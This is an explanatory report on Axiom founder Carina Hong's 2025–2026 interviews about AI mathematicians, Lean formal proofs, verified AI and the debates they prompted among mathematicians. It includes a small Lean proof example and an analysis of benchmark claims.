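# Carina Hong's interviews and podcast appearances on AI and mathematics, 2025 to 2026

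## Carina Hong, Axiom and the record of her interviews

Carina Hong is the founder and chief executive of Axiom, a Silicon Valley startup that builds artificial intelligence (AI) to prove mathematical statements in a form a computer can check. Since Axiom launched in fall 2025, she has explained its aims on podcasts, in the press and in talks. In the first months she mostly described the goal as an "AI mathematician". By spring 2026 she was talking more about "verified AI", her term for AI whose outputs come with machine-checked proofs of correctness.

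Hong grew up in Guangzhou, China, and came to mathematics through a free olympiad program. She finished degrees in mathematics and physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in three years, according to Slice of MIT's alumni profile *First Generation Grad Excels in Math and Law*. Her work there led to nine journal papers, according to TWIML AI's *Carina Hong*, and to the 2023 Morgan Prize, which three American mathematical societies award jointly for undergraduate research. She then went to Oxford on a Rhodes Scholarship for a master's degree in neuroscience. After that she enrolled at Stanford for a doctorate in mathematics and a law degree at the same time, and left in 2025 to run Axiom.

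### The company

The idea for Axiom came out of conversations in a coffee shop near Stanford, where Hong met Shubho Sengupta, an AI researcher at Meta. According to Ngo's *Building math AI startup* (2025), Hong founded the company in March 2025 and left Stanford only after its first funding round closed in September. Ngo describes Sengupta, now chief technology officer, as her first hire; other reports call him a co-founder. While Hong was still a student, The Information reported that she had no product yet and was in talks to raise $50 million at a valuation of $300 million to $500 million. She eventually raised $64 million at a valuation of $300 million, the bottom of that range. The venture firm B Capital led the round, and Greycroft, Madrona and Menlo Ventures joined it, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Axiom gets $64M to develop new knowledge with advanced mathematics* (2025).

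Axiom launched publicly on September 30, 2025. Two B Capital investors, Girma and Erlich (2025), announced their stake in Axiom that day in *Toward Mathematical Superintelligence*, and Forbes ran a profile of Hong. SiliconANGLE covered the launch on October 2 as that day's news, which explains the later date in some accounts. The introduction to an interview in Thought Economics mistakenly puts the launch in 2024.

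The date the work began is more open to disagreement. Hong puts it in July 2025. In *AGI Needs Formal Reasoning. Carina Hong is Building it at Axiom*, a later conversation with Madrona, one of her investors, she recalled starting on the day of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad with folding tables, no money and no software. Writers who call Axiom nine months old in the spring of 2026 are counting from July, and those who call it slightly older are counting from closer to its legal founding.

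In March 2026 the company raised another $200 million at a valuation of $1.6 billion, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). That is more than five times its valuation six months earlier. Menlo Ventures led the round, according to InforCapital, and the other three seed investors put in more money. Ngo counted 17 employees at Axiom in December 2025, many of them from Meta's research laboratories. The best known was Ken Ono, a number theorist who had mentored Hong and who took leave from the University of Virginia to become Axiom's "founding mathematician". His job is to write problems hard enough to find the limits of the company's systems.

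### How Lean checks a proof

Nearly everything Hong says about Axiom depends on the difference between an informal proof and a formal one. Mathematicians mostly write informal proofs, in ordinary prose with symbols where they help. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a mathematician might write the numbers as 2*a* and 2*b*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. Their sum is 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*), which is twice a whole number and therefore even. This proof convinces readers who can fill in the steps it skips, such as the rule for taking out the factor of 2. A proof of several hundred pages skips many such steps, and a mistake in one of them can go unnoticed for years.

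A formal proof skips nothing. Its author writes it in a language such as Lean, a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs in which a computer can check every step. In Lean the same claim looks like this:

```
theorem even_sum (m n : Int)
    (hm : ∃ a : Int, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b : Int, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c : Int, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
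  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The first three lines, up to the word `by`, are the statement that if *m* and *n* are each twice some integer, then so is *m* + *n*. The symbol ∃ means "there exists". The rest is the proof. The two `obtain` lines give the names *a* and *b* to the integers that exist by assumption. The last line gives *a* + *b* as the integer *c* and calls `omega`, a routine for simple integer arithmetic, to prove that *m* + *n* = 2(*a* + *b*). The routine must produce a chain of elementary logical steps, which Lean's kernel, the core program that does the final checking, checks one at a time. If someone changes *a* + *b* in the last line to *a* + 2*b*, the equation no longer follows and Lean reports an error.

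An easier way to judge a machine's mathematics is to check only its final answer. Suppose a test asks for the remainder when 3,748 + 1,926 is divided by 2. The right answer is 0. A model might get there by adding the numbers, by knowing that sums of even numbers are even, or by guessing, and a program that compares answers gives full marks in all three cases. The method also can't be used for statements with no final answer to compare, such as "The sum of any two even numbers is even" and most of the theorems in a research journal. Hong told Thought Economics that a prover, an AI system that tries to produce a formal proof of a given statement, should generate "full proofs with clear intermediate steps" and not just numbers. She told Madrona that mathematics becomes most interesting for AI training when the reward is for the proof.

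Axiom's prover, AxiomProver, translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and looks for a proof, and a separate checker verifies each step, according to Axios. Mathematicians then write a conventional article to go with the formal proof.

The translation is the weak point, because Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement as written, not that the statement is the one its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the Lean version is false. Lean still compiles the statement because it is properly formed, but it will not compile a proof of it.

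A false statement can't be proved, but Lean will accept a proof of a true statement that is weaker than the intended one, and only a reader will notice the difference. OpenAI released several hundred mathematics papers in October 2026, about 290 of them with Lean code. By Xena's count, the code for roughly 38 of those does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. Lean itself can also have faults. Xena mentions a soundness bug, the kind of error that could let a false result pass.

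*Meet the 24-Year-Old Who Raised $64M to Build an AI Mathematician* (Harvey, 2025) summarizes Hong's answer to the question of who checks the checker: a three-line statement can lead to a proof that no person ever needs to review. That is right for the even numbers above, where a reader can check three lines and ignore the rest. It applies less well to the large theorems Axiom has since taken on. In October 2026 the company released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The final statement is short, but its meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully, and judged the best evidence for the statement to be that Axiom's code proves it. That is decent evidence, since an error in a definition would quite likely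 have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove, but it is not the same as a person having read the definitions.

### The appearances

The record of Hong's interviews is uneven. The later Madrona interview and the Thought Economics interview are available as full text. Turing Post also published a transcript, but an AI tool edited it, and the editors ask readers to watch the video as well. Several podcasts have notes instead of transcripts. TWIML AI's *Building an AI Mathematician with Carina Hong* (2025) lists subjects and further reading, while Weights & Biases, the software company behind the podcast *Gradient Dissent*, gives a few sentences. The Neuron's *This 24-Year-Old Raised $64M to Build an AI* (2025) has a one-paragraph description, and Harvey's article adds timestamped highlights. Konrad's *'Math Is AGI'* (2026) combines chapter titles with a few quotations, and Latent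 Space's *Scaling Past Informal AI* accompanies a 90-minute conversation.

| Date | Outlet and host | Format | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | Forbes, Rashi Shrivastava | Press profile | The founding of Axiom and an AI that solves hard problems and sets harder ones |
| The day after the launch | Madrona, with Byron Cook of Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Panel | Trust in AI and machine-checked reasoning |
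| November 4, 2025 | TWIML AI, Sam Charrington | Podcast | Why AI for mathematics is possible now; the shortage of Lean data |
| Late 2025 | The Wall Street Journal | Press feature | Ken Ono's move to Axiom |
| Late 2025 | Business Insider, Geoff Weiss | Press interview | Recruiting researchers from Meta |
| December 30, 2025 | The Neuron | Podcast | "Mathematical superintelligence" and its uses |
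| Late 2025 or early 2026 | Turing Post, Ksenia Se | Video interview | Turning informal proofs into Lean; specialized against general AI |
| Between December 2025 and March 2026 | Thought Economics | Written questions and answers | The parts of an AI mathematician; hiring and leadership |
| Undated | Weights & Biases, Lukas Biewald | Podcast | Verification as the bottleneck in high-stakes systems |
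| April 2, 2026 | Upstarts Podcast, Alex Konrad | Podcast | "Math is AGI"; proofs for computer code |
| Spring 2026 | Madrona, Matt McIlwain | Podcast with transcript | Verified AI; checking hardware and software |
| 2026 | Latent Space | Podcast | Formal against informal AI |
| June 2026 | Formal Verification Summit | Talk | Formal verification |

Hong also appeared on Prateek Joshi's *Infinite Curiosity*, Matt Turck's *MAD Podcast* and TBPN, John Coogan and Jordi Hays's live technology show.

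Two of the dates are inferences. In the Thought Economics interview, Hong mentions the Putnam, a university mathematics competition that Axiom's system attempted in December 2025, but gives the company's funding as $64 million, so the interview must have taken place before the March round. In the later Madrona interview, she counts seven research papers posted online. Axios counted eight in late May 2026, so the Madrona interview probably took place before then.

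The interviews are good evidence of what Hong claimed and how her emphasis changed, but much weaker evidence that her claims are true. Almost every figure in them comes from Hong, who was raising money and hiring for much of the period, and few of the hosts could test one. Madrona had a stake in the answers. McIlwain says at the start that he has been an investor "from day one", and when Hong reports a score of nearly 99% on a test of software verification, he calls it incredible and moves on without asking how Axiom measured it. The transcript also needs some care, since it has Hong describing proofs as hundreds of lines of "link code", where she must have said Lean code.

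The press coverage is less independent than its volume suggests. Ngo's article draws on Forbes, The Wall Street Journal and Business Insider, so a remark that appears in all of them may come from a single conversation. Retelling can also inflate a claim. Harvey credits Axiom with solving a problem that had been open for 130 years and disproving a conjecture that had stood for 30. But Hong told Thought Economics that members of her team had "previously" disproved the conjecture, and the introduction to that interview credits François Charton, who joined Axiom from Meta, with having used language models on a century-old problem. Both results seem to be work that researchers did before joining Axiom.

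After July 2026 the record consists mostly of Axiom's own releases, along with some press coverage, such as a November article in IEEE Spectrum on the company's attempt to formalize all of mathematics. The releases are partisan too, but unlike a podcast, they can give readers a way to check a claim. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists Hong (as Letong Hong) as principal investigator of a 43-million-line proof and links to the code, so anyone with a large enough computer can verify it.

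## October 2025 to January 2026: the AI mathematician as she first described it

Hong made her case at length the day after the launch, on a panel with Byron Cook, who leads the automated reasoning group at AWS. In the transcript, Madrona's *Can We Trust AI?*, she argues that the AI models of the time learned largely from human preferences, which can't settle whether a proof is right. Even on hard high-school proofs, she said, the models got the intermediate steps wrong. Lean can check a proof directly. Developers could instead have other models vote on it, but she said this took 10,000 to 100,000 votes and became extremely expensive as the problems got harder.

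She also argued that the world has too few exceptional reasoners. Srinivasa Ramanujan died at 32, leaving notebooks of formulas that took other mathematicians decades to prove, and Évariste Galois died in a duel at 20 (Hong said 22). Even the work such people complete can take 200 or 300 years to be used in machines or markets. Hong imagined billions of AI mathematicians working with chip designers, programmers and traders. Nobody could read all their proofs, so a computer would have to check them. Checking would also let AI agents share results without passing on mistakes.

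She gave nearly the same explanation in each interview for why this had become possible. Language models had become good at rough, informal reasoning, other advances had made AI good at writing code, and Lean had grown from a hobby for a few enthusiasts into a language with a large community. In Turing Post's *What AI Is Missing for Real Reasoning?*, she said that researchers had been excited about formal verification as early as the 1980s but had no language models. Formal verification uses machine-checked logic to prove that a program or circuit does what it should. She placed Axiom between AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that she called purely formal, and the general language models of companies like OpenAI.

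### A prover, a conjecturer and a knowledge base

The design has three main parts, plus a translator that connects them.

Hong explained to the panel that a mathematical proof can be written as a computer program, a link called the Curry–Howard correspondence. Lean checks the program and returns either a check mark or an error message, and the prover uses the error to revise its attempt. Informal reasoning also helps. In her 2026 interview with Madrona, Hong described a method from the paper *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, in which a model writes an ordinary proof, turns it into a Lean outline with gaps, and then fills the gaps one by one.

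The knowledge base records what mathematicians already know. Hong described it to Turing Post as a graph in which the nodes are results and the links are citations. When the prover proves a conjecture, the new theorem becomes a node in the graph. The system can also add new definitions if they help pose or solve later problems.

The conjecturer proposes new statements for the prover to attempt. Hong said her "eureka moment" came from AlphaGeometry, another Google DeepMind system. Its developers turned triangles, circles and intersection points into a symbolic language, generated new problems in that language, and translated them back into figures. She also cited STP, a Stanford project that starts with high-school problems already written in Lean and generates new statements from them. The prover's results then determine the conjecturer's reward.

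Her colleagues François Charton and Alberto Bietti worked on more modest programs, which produce mathematical objects, such as graphs with unusual properties, and leave people to spot a pattern and state the conjecture. Axiom's *Attacking Hard Open Problems* presents this work as the complement to proving, because a construction shows that something is possible and a proof shows what must be true. At the end of 2025, the part of conjecturing that Axiom could best demonstrate still needed a person to formulate the conjecture itself.

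Autoformalization, the use of AI to turn informal statements and proofs into Lean, links the parts of the system. Most mathematics exists only in prose, so without autoformalization the knowledge base would contain little that the prover could use. Hong also wanted the system to translate Lean back into prose, so that mathematicians could read what it found. She told Thought Economics that autoformalization matters at least as much as proving.

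### How the loop improves, and how it stalls

The prover and the conjecturer are meant to train each other. For example, if the knowledge base contains the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even, the conjecturer might propose that the sum of two odd numbers is also even. If the prover finds a proof and Lean accepts it, the theorem goes into the knowledge base, and the conjecturer then proposes something harder. If the prover fails, the conjecturer can create what Hong called a curriculum by setting easier problems that lead up to the hard one.

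Now suppose the conjecturer proposes two harder statements:

- No two positive *n*th powers add up to another *n*th power, when *n* is 3 or more.
- No three positive fourth powers add up to another fourth power.

The first is Fermat's Last Theorem, which is true but took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. The second, which Leonhard Euler conjectured in the eighteenth century, is false. Its smallest counterexample, found in 1988, is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴. Hong told Thought Economics that the system should look for counterexamples before it attempts a proof, but a search through small numbers would find none for either statement. A weak prover would then fail at both and leave the same record of failed attempts, even though the prover is at fault in the first case, where a proof exists, and the conjecturer is at fault in the second, where there is no proof to find.

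Hong raised this difficulty in the Turing Post interview. When the loop makes no progress, she said, researchers have trouble telling whether the problem is the prover or the conjecture, and many were still working on it. More attempts may not help much, because a prover with a 1% chance of finding a proof on each independent try will still fail 16 times in a row about 85% of the time. The system can also try to disprove the statement, but for the fourth powers it would have to find those three large numbers. Hong told Thought Economics that conjecturing is an open research problem because a system can't run a conjecture to see whether it is good.

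Researchers had already built a small version of the loop. *Learning Formal Mathematics* (2024) describes an agent that began with only the axioms of propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory. It learned to pose and prove statements that were hard but still within its reach. The researchers also got extra training examples from its proof searches by treating statements a search had reached as if they had been its goal. This is good evidence that the loop can start with almost no mathematical knowledge, but weaker evidence about research mathematics, where there are vastly more possible statements and most of the true ones are dull.

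A conjecturer could also produce an endless supply of true but dull statements, going from the theorem about even numbers to the sum of three even numbers, then four, and so on. Harvey mentions a "brilliant trick" for avoiding millions of useless theorems, and says that the AI detects novelty by looking for proofs that connect two separate branches, such as algebra and combinatorics. That may be a reasonable test of novelty, but a theorem that connects two branches can still be uninteresting.

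### A hundred thousand to one

The obstacle Hong mentioned most often was the shortage of Lean code for training AI models. She estimated that the internet held about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Python, a popular programming language, and about ten million of Lean, or about 100,000 times as much Python as Lean.

Hong gave these as rough figures, but even if she was off by a factor of ten, a model would still have seen far less Lean than Python.

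The shortage makes autoformalization a chicken-and-egg problem. The obvious way to get more Lean is to translate some of the vast amount of mathematics written in prose, but a model needs to be trained on a lot of Lean to translate well. Hong ruled out paying experts to write it all by hand. She told Turing Post that even for test problems, a proven solution cost $200 to $300 at olympiad level and perhaps $1,000 at doctoral qualifying exam level. Ten thousand of the harder kind would have cost about $10 million, roughly a sixth of the money Axiom had raised.

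She told the panel that Axiom instead generated training data automatically. Lean makes this easier by filtering out incorrect proofs. If a weak model produces a hundred proofs and only one is right, Lean can reject the other ninety-nine, and the model can train on the one that is left. This filtering does not catch mistranslated statements.

The shortage has since eased a great deal. In February 2026, mathematicians working with Gauss, an autoformalization model from the startup Math, Inc., finished verifying the proofs that had won Maryna Viazovska a Fields Medal, according to The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’*. Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups is 43 million lines long. Even at one token per line, that is more than four times as much Lean as Hong thought existed in 2025.

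### Superintelligence without generality

In the fall of 2025, Hong defined "superintelligence" in two ways. On the panel, she said a superintelligent model sets itself new problems, solves them with complete correctness, and uses the results to set harder ones. By December, she was defining it by field, telling Turing Post that a system could be superintelligent at mathematics and still be no use at folding laundry. She called this "mathematical superintelligence" and preferred the term to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which she said she did not quite understand.

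She explained the difference by picturing all problems as a plate. Easy ones, such as 1 + 1 = 2, are in the middle. The hardest are on the rim: curing cancer at the north, the Riemann hypothesis at the west, a novel worthy of the Nobel Prize at the south, and physical intelligence at the east. She said people who want AGI start with a small disc in the middle and widen it until it reaches the rim everywhere at once. Axiom picks one point on the rim and heads straight for it. "In fact, my model might not be very good at poetry," she added.

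The image makes specialization seem to take less work, since a line covers much less of the plate than a disc. But it also depends on the assumption that progress in one direction does not help in another. If training on code, prose and science makes a model better at mathematics, the people widening the disc may reach the western rim first. This happened with the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician working with Claude, a general-purpose model, resolved in November 2026. *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists it among the problems resolved with substantial help from AI.

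Ksenia Se, who interviewed Hong for Turing Post, asked whether giant general models would eventually absorb specialist ones. Hong did not really answer at first. She praised Periodic Labs, a science startup that had launched within days of Axiom, and argued that AI would shorten the century it can take for a basic discovery to reach the economy. When Se returned to the question, Hong said, "Yes, I bet on the specific model." She did not explain why a general model would fail to catch up.

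Hong told Thought Economics that combining ordinary language with a language a machine can check lets a smaller model learn more from less data, and she cited Axiom's Putnam result as confirmation. That would help a startup with limited computing power, but large laboratories can use Lean too. Axiom's hybrid method also benefits when general models get better at informal reasoning, so the company never relied purely on specialized models. By January 2026, *Import AI 442* (Clark, 2026) was describing a shift from highly specialized mathematics models toward general-purpose ones. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells general models, and so had a stake in that view, but the year's results mostly supported it.

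### From mathematics to chips, trading and law

Hong presented mathematics as only part of the business. *Who is Carina Hong, the 24-year-old Stanford dropout drawing Big Tech talent* (Ngo, 2025) quotes her calling it the perfect "sandbox" for building superintelligence. According to Harvey's summary of the Neuron episode, she called mathematics the "bedrock" because skill in it transfers to coding, physics, finance or even tax law, but skill in those fields does not transfer back to mathematics. That last claim matters most to Axiom because, if skill transferred equally well in both directions, a company could start with code, which has far more data and paying customers, and get the mathematics as a by-product.

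As evidence, she told Thought Economics that models that are excellent at mathematics and code also do extremely well on legal benchmarks, though she named none. She added that many top law students have backgrounds in science and engineering, and find the "flowchart-like" parts of contract, tax and bankruptcy law straightforward. Hong had seen some of this herself while studying law at Stanford, and she called it anecdotal.

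Neither observation shows that mathematics causes the skill at law. A model might be good at all three because it is large and its developers trained it on a lot of text. A physics graduate who gets into a leading law school is likely to be good at exams in general. A better test would be to train two copies of the same model, giving only one extra mathematics, and compare their legal reasoning. Hong described no such experiment in either the Turing Post or the Thought Economics interview.

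Her case for chips and software is stronger because it depends less on transfer. An engineer can state in logic what a circuit or program should do, and a prover can then work on that statement much as it would on a theorem. Cook told the panel that AWS had been using such methods for years, and that financial companies moved work to AWS because it had proved its cryptography correct. Cook also said it is surprisingly hard to decide what should be true. To stop a chatbot from making false statements about medical leave, for example, someone must first write the law's rules in logic. Hong's suggestion that AI might cut the time needed to verify a protocol from three years to two weeks was hypothetical.

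Hong made her biggest promises about finance. She had worked at XTX Markets, a trading firm, and she imagined small funds renting AI mathematicians for $5 an hour instead of hiring traders whose pay starts at $20 million a year. She described these AI collaborators as "bound to be correct", but that is true only of their mathematics. Lean can check a proof that a strategy makes money if prices behave in a certain way, but it can't check whether prices will behave that way.

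By spring 2026 she had summed up the argument as "math is AGI" and added that mathematics is more or less free, whereas data on hardware and software is commercially valuable. She also conceded that the transfer is not universal, since nobody can make a good poet this way.

### What would be left for mathematicians

In the Turing Post interview, Hong herself raised the question of why human mathematicians should exist once machines became superintelligent, which she said one might ask if people and machines were good at exactly the same things. She answered that they find different things hard, so they have reason to work together. Ken Ono made a similar point to Physics Today, saying that Axiom's tools should give certainty about proofs but that this was not an argument for taking people out of the judging.

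The argument describes the AI of 2025 well enough. Hong thought those models made good secretaries, able to find a result in an old paper or a German mathematician's notebook, but were poor at creating new mathematics. It is less clear why the difference should last. Axiom's design has the machine pose questions as well as answer them, and Hong wanted it to learn to build theories too. If that worked, people and machines might still find different things hard, but there would be less that only people could do.

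In her 2026 interview with Madrona, Hong went further and said that "we all yearn for a superhuman mathematician", whether or not people admit it. She said she came to feel this by talking to Charton and Ono, who both left other jobs to help build one. Lawyers might fear an AI lawyer because it would take their jobs, she said, but mathematicians share the goal of pursuing knowledge, and there "isn't a lot of ego" about who reaches it.

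Others do not share the feeling. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) covered an August 2026 meeting of top mathematicians at OpenAI's offices, where the mathematician Daniel Litt saw a chance that human expertise in mathematics would be "totally lost". A group of mathematicians issued an 11-page declaration that questions the common goal. According to Scientific American, they noted that mathematicians choose problems that may lead to new ideas, while technology companies may choose ones that show off their models.

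David Bessis, a former research mathematician who later founded a machine-learning company, accepts Hong's premise that AI is superhuman in some ways and subhuman in others, but draws a much darker conclusion in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026). Bessis argues that the point of mathematics is human understanding, and that theorems were only ever a convenient way to measure it. The measure worked because people could rarely prove a hard theorem without first inventing a concept that made it easier to think about. The profession could therefore give jobs and prizes for proving theorems and get the concepts as well. An AI that proves a theorem without inventing such a concept meets the profession's standard for reward without contributing the understanding that the standard was meant to measure.

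Bessis's main example is the Viazovska formalization. Volunteers had spent years on the project, partly to produce definitions that others could reuse in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Math, Inc. finished first, with about 200,000 lines that Bessis says contain nothing a person can readily understand or build on. That left little credit for anyone doing the slower work. Bessis expects formal mathematics to split into a readable layer and a layer of "Mathslop", results known to be correct that nobody has ever understood. The quarrel also counts against Hong's remark about ego, since much of it was about who finished first.

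Bessis complains that investors in AI-for-mathematics startups seem to treat mathematics as a closed game like chess. The criticism does not fully apply to Hong, who told Turing Post that research depends on building theories and introducing useful concepts, that olympiad problems do not measure this work, and that the field was "totally lacking benchmarks" for it. Axiom hoped to supply such benchmarks, but Bessis thinks that understanding can't be benchmarked. If he is right, a system trained on rewards from Lean will keep improving at proofs faster than at ideas.

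The profession has since moved some way toward Bessis. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) argue that AI will not make mathematicians obsolete but should end an "ownership culture" built on priority and publication records. In October 2026, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard's Center for Mathematical Sciences and Applications (CMSA). Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends giving less weight to the first proof of a result, especially when AI can produce the argument with little work, and more to explanation, new questions and the upkeep of shared libraries. It counts turning a verified AI proof into readable mathematics as an important contribution. This is a version of the collaboration Hong described, in which people do the understanding, but it depends on whether universities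 will pay for it. Participants also suggested that, for now, departments might let job applicants submit research statements that don't mention future research.

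## February to July 2026: from proving theorems to verifying code and chips

Hong had talked about verifying software and hardware since fall 2025, but mostly as a use for an AI mathematician. In 2026 this became the main subject. On February 5 she and Biewald (2026) discussed verification as the bottleneck in high-stakes AI systems in *The $64M Bet on an AI That Has to Be Right*. Three weeks later, The MAD Podcast's *AI That Can Prove It's Right* (2026) presented verification as the "missing layer" in AI, though it still opened with why the world needs an AI mathematician. In mid-March, after the $200 million round, she described verified AI as infrastructure for checking all AI-generated code and reasoning, according to TBPN Digest's *Axiom Math raises $200M to build mathematical superintelligence using formal verification* (2026).

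On three subjects, her statements from 2025 and 2026 look quite different side by side.

| Subject | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | "I don't quite know what it means" (Turing Post, December) | "Math is AGI" (Konrad, April 2); no "other possible future" than verified AI (Latent Space, June) |
| The purpose of verification | Some fields need "absolute right or wrong answers" (Madrona, October) | "Not about erasing hallucination or catching mistakes" (Konrad, April 2); "scaling brilliance" (Latent Space, June) |
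| Recursive self-improvement | Part of "the amazing future" (Madrona, October) | "I don't want to talk about recursive self-improvement" (Madrona, spring) |

The Latent Space episode came out in June, but Hong probably recorded it around the time of the March funding round, since ZenML's detailed notes on the conversation, *Formal Verification and Verified AI for Mathematical Reasoning at Scale*, describe Axiom as seven or eight months old.

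### "Math is AGI"

Hong explained the slogan most fully in the spring interview with Madrona. She said "AGI" had an emotional element, the belief that reasoning will become so abundant that people can have copies of any genius they like, all working together. Others use it to mean the time when such abilities reach everyone's work and daily life. She did not choose between these meanings. Mathematics is AGI, she said, "because that is the starting point of reasoning". Axiom would start with mathematics and code, then move to engineering in the physical world, and then to everything else.

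She gave two reasons for starting there. Laboratory experiments are slow, while a proof can be checked and revised quickly. Mathematics also has so little data that researchers have to solve the hard problems early, whereas the abundance of code let them make easy progress on coding at first. In 2025 she had described this shortage of data as one of Axiom's main bottlenecks.

The slogan fits poorly with her earlier picture of problems as a plate, in which Axiom headed straight for one point on the rim and left poetry and laundry to others. She now meant the route through mathematics to reach much of the rest of the rim too. This was mainly a larger claim about how far Axiom's results would transfer, rather than a change of mind about its method.

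She argued that verified AI is inevitable, mostly on grounds of symmetry. She compared generative AI to a huge building resting on two bricks, language models and predictive analytics. Both are probabilistic, so she thought it made sense to add something deterministic. She also said that programming gives an output, while mathematics gives a property. A number might be someone's age, but the number alone does not show that it is. This distinction is a good reason to want proofs where mistakes have serious consequences, but it does not make them inevitable. Programmers already check AI-written code with compilers and tests, which are also deterministic, and many will keep doing so unless proofs become easy enough to be worth the extra work.

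Axiom's first piece of this infrastructure was AXLE, the Axiom Lean Engine, a free set of 14 tools for checking, repairing and transforming Lean proofs. Hong said that people used it with all sorts of models, including competitors', and that she was shocked by how many were verifying things in blockchain. ZenML describes a much larger ambition, in which the leading AI laboratories would call Axiom's service for verification and the market would be "all code".

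### Hallucination and Ramanujan

Hong told Madrona that hallucination by language models had "never been" her main motivation. When she looked into formal theorem proving in 2022 or 2023, she expected people to eventually bring it under control. She said some people build to limit what can go wrong, but she preferred to build things that expand what people can do.

Her interviews from 2025 partly support this. She did not mention hallucination on the October panel or in her answers to Turing Post, and she spent much of the panel on the shortage of great reasoners. But preventing errors was central to her case for having a computer check AI agents' work. She also told Turing Post that companies in heavily regulated industries needed formal verification for compliance. Her account of her motives may well be true, but in 2025 she was selling protection against mistakes as well as new discoveries.

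Matt Kraning and C.C. Gong of Menlo Ventures, which led Axiom's March round, wrote that code that "frequently works" was a "terrifying standard" for critical infrastructure, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). They added that hallucinations were built into the architecture of language models and would not go away with the next generation. Hong thought hallucinations could be controlled. If she is right, the need Menlo described will shrink, and Axiom will depend more on her other argument.

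That argument relies on Srinivasa Ramanujan, whom Hong had used on the October panel as an example of how rare great reasoners are. In 2026 she focused instead on his time at Cambridge, where G. H. Hardy persuaded him to write proofs rather than rely on intuition. She said this made him a more powerful mathematician. According to Latent Space, writing out the details of a proof can give its author new ideas, and other people can then trust the result and build on it. Hong called this "scaling" and "compounding" brilliance.

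The story is a good argument for proof but a weaker one for Lean, because Ramanujan learned to write informal proofs for other mathematicians, and no machine checked them. Hong needed a technical argument to show that Lean has a similar effect on AI.

### An exact reward

The technical argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. With Lean, a proof earns the reward if and only if the kernel accepts it. Without Lean, developers can ask people or another model to judge informal proofs, but these judges make mistakes.

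If a model makes 1,000 attempts at a theorem and 50 are correct, a judge that accepts every correct proof and 5% of the wrong ones will reward 50 correct proofs and about 48 wrong ones, so nearly half of what the model learns from is wrong. On a harder theorem with only 5 correct attempts, the same judge will reward about 50 wrong proofs, and more than 90% of the rewarded attempts will be wrong. Lean would reward only the correct proofs in both cases, barring faults in Lean itself. The advantage of an exact check therefore grows as problems get harder, and Hong wanted to work on the harder problems.

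GRPO (group relative policy optimization) updates a model using rewards, which can come from Lean's proof checks or another source, so the two are not alternatives, although Latent Space contrasts them. The important difference is the source of the reward. Even with an exact reward, the model learns nothing when every attempt fails. ZenML reports that AxiomProver reduces this problem by splitting a goal into smaller ones and backtracking when a route fails, with proof trees growing from 40 nodes to 4,000.

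Training a prover on its own accepted proofs brings up recursive self-improvement again, the idea of AI getting better at improving itself. Hong had been eager to discuss this in October. In the spring she raised it herself while explaining why coding differs from other business uses of AI, but declined to go into it, saying only that coding was "autocatalytic", like a chemical reaction whose product speeds up the reaction. Almost immediately afterwards, she said that an AI able to do AI research was "not far" off. She could have meant an AI that gets papers into the main AI conferences or, a much higher bar, one as good as a researcher at a leading laboratory.

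The evidence for this shift is the weakest of the three. It consists of one aside, and Hong did not explain her reluctance. ZenML describes plans to feed AxiomProver's daily mathematical work back into its training, and the notes call this recursive self-improvement. Hong seems to have become more careful with the phrase without giving up the aim.

### 187 out of 189

Hong's main evidence that skill in mathematics transfers to software was a score of 187 out of 189 on Verina, a benchmark for writing code in Lean and proving it correct. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, give an example that removes one element from a list. Counting positions from 0, removing position 2 from [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] should leave [1, 2, 4, 5]. The task has two main parts besides the program:

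- **The specification.** The position must be inside the list. The result must be one element shorter, everything before the removed element must stay where it was, and everything after it must move one place to the left.
- **The proof.** It must show that the program meets the specification for every list and every valid position, where a test would try only a few.

Hong compared Axiom's result with scores of 11% to 12% for two specialized provers, and Latent Space compared it with 4.9% for OpenAI's o3. Those baselines come from the Verina paper, which first appeared in May 2025, and are for one attempt per task. The best specialized prover's score rose from 11.2% to 20.1% when it could revise its proof up to 64 times using Lean's error messages. Neither Latent Space nor Madrona reports how many attempts AxiomProver had.

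It is also unclear exactly what Axiom measured. The baselines are for proving that a program supplied by the benchmark is correct. ZenML describes Axiom's 187 as tasks in which the system wrote both the program and the proof. A result from Harmonic, a rival startup, suggests this may be right. *Aristotle Learns to Code* reports that Harmonic's system proved 160 of the supplied programs correct and proved that another 23 did not meet their specifications. That leaves at most 166 that any system could prove correct, so Axiom can't have proved 187 of the original programs correct. It must have written new programs, counted disproofs as successes, or used a corrected version of the benchmark.

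Hong's score was impressive in early 2026 but would not stand out now. *Eureka* (2026), which gathers results up to November, lists 100% for Aleph Prover, from the startup Logical Intelligence, but does not report how many of those results were disproofs. The four agent systems it lists, which revise their work using Lean's feedback, all scored at least 84.7%. General-purpose models without that feedback scored 10.6% to 19.6%, even with 128 attempts per task.

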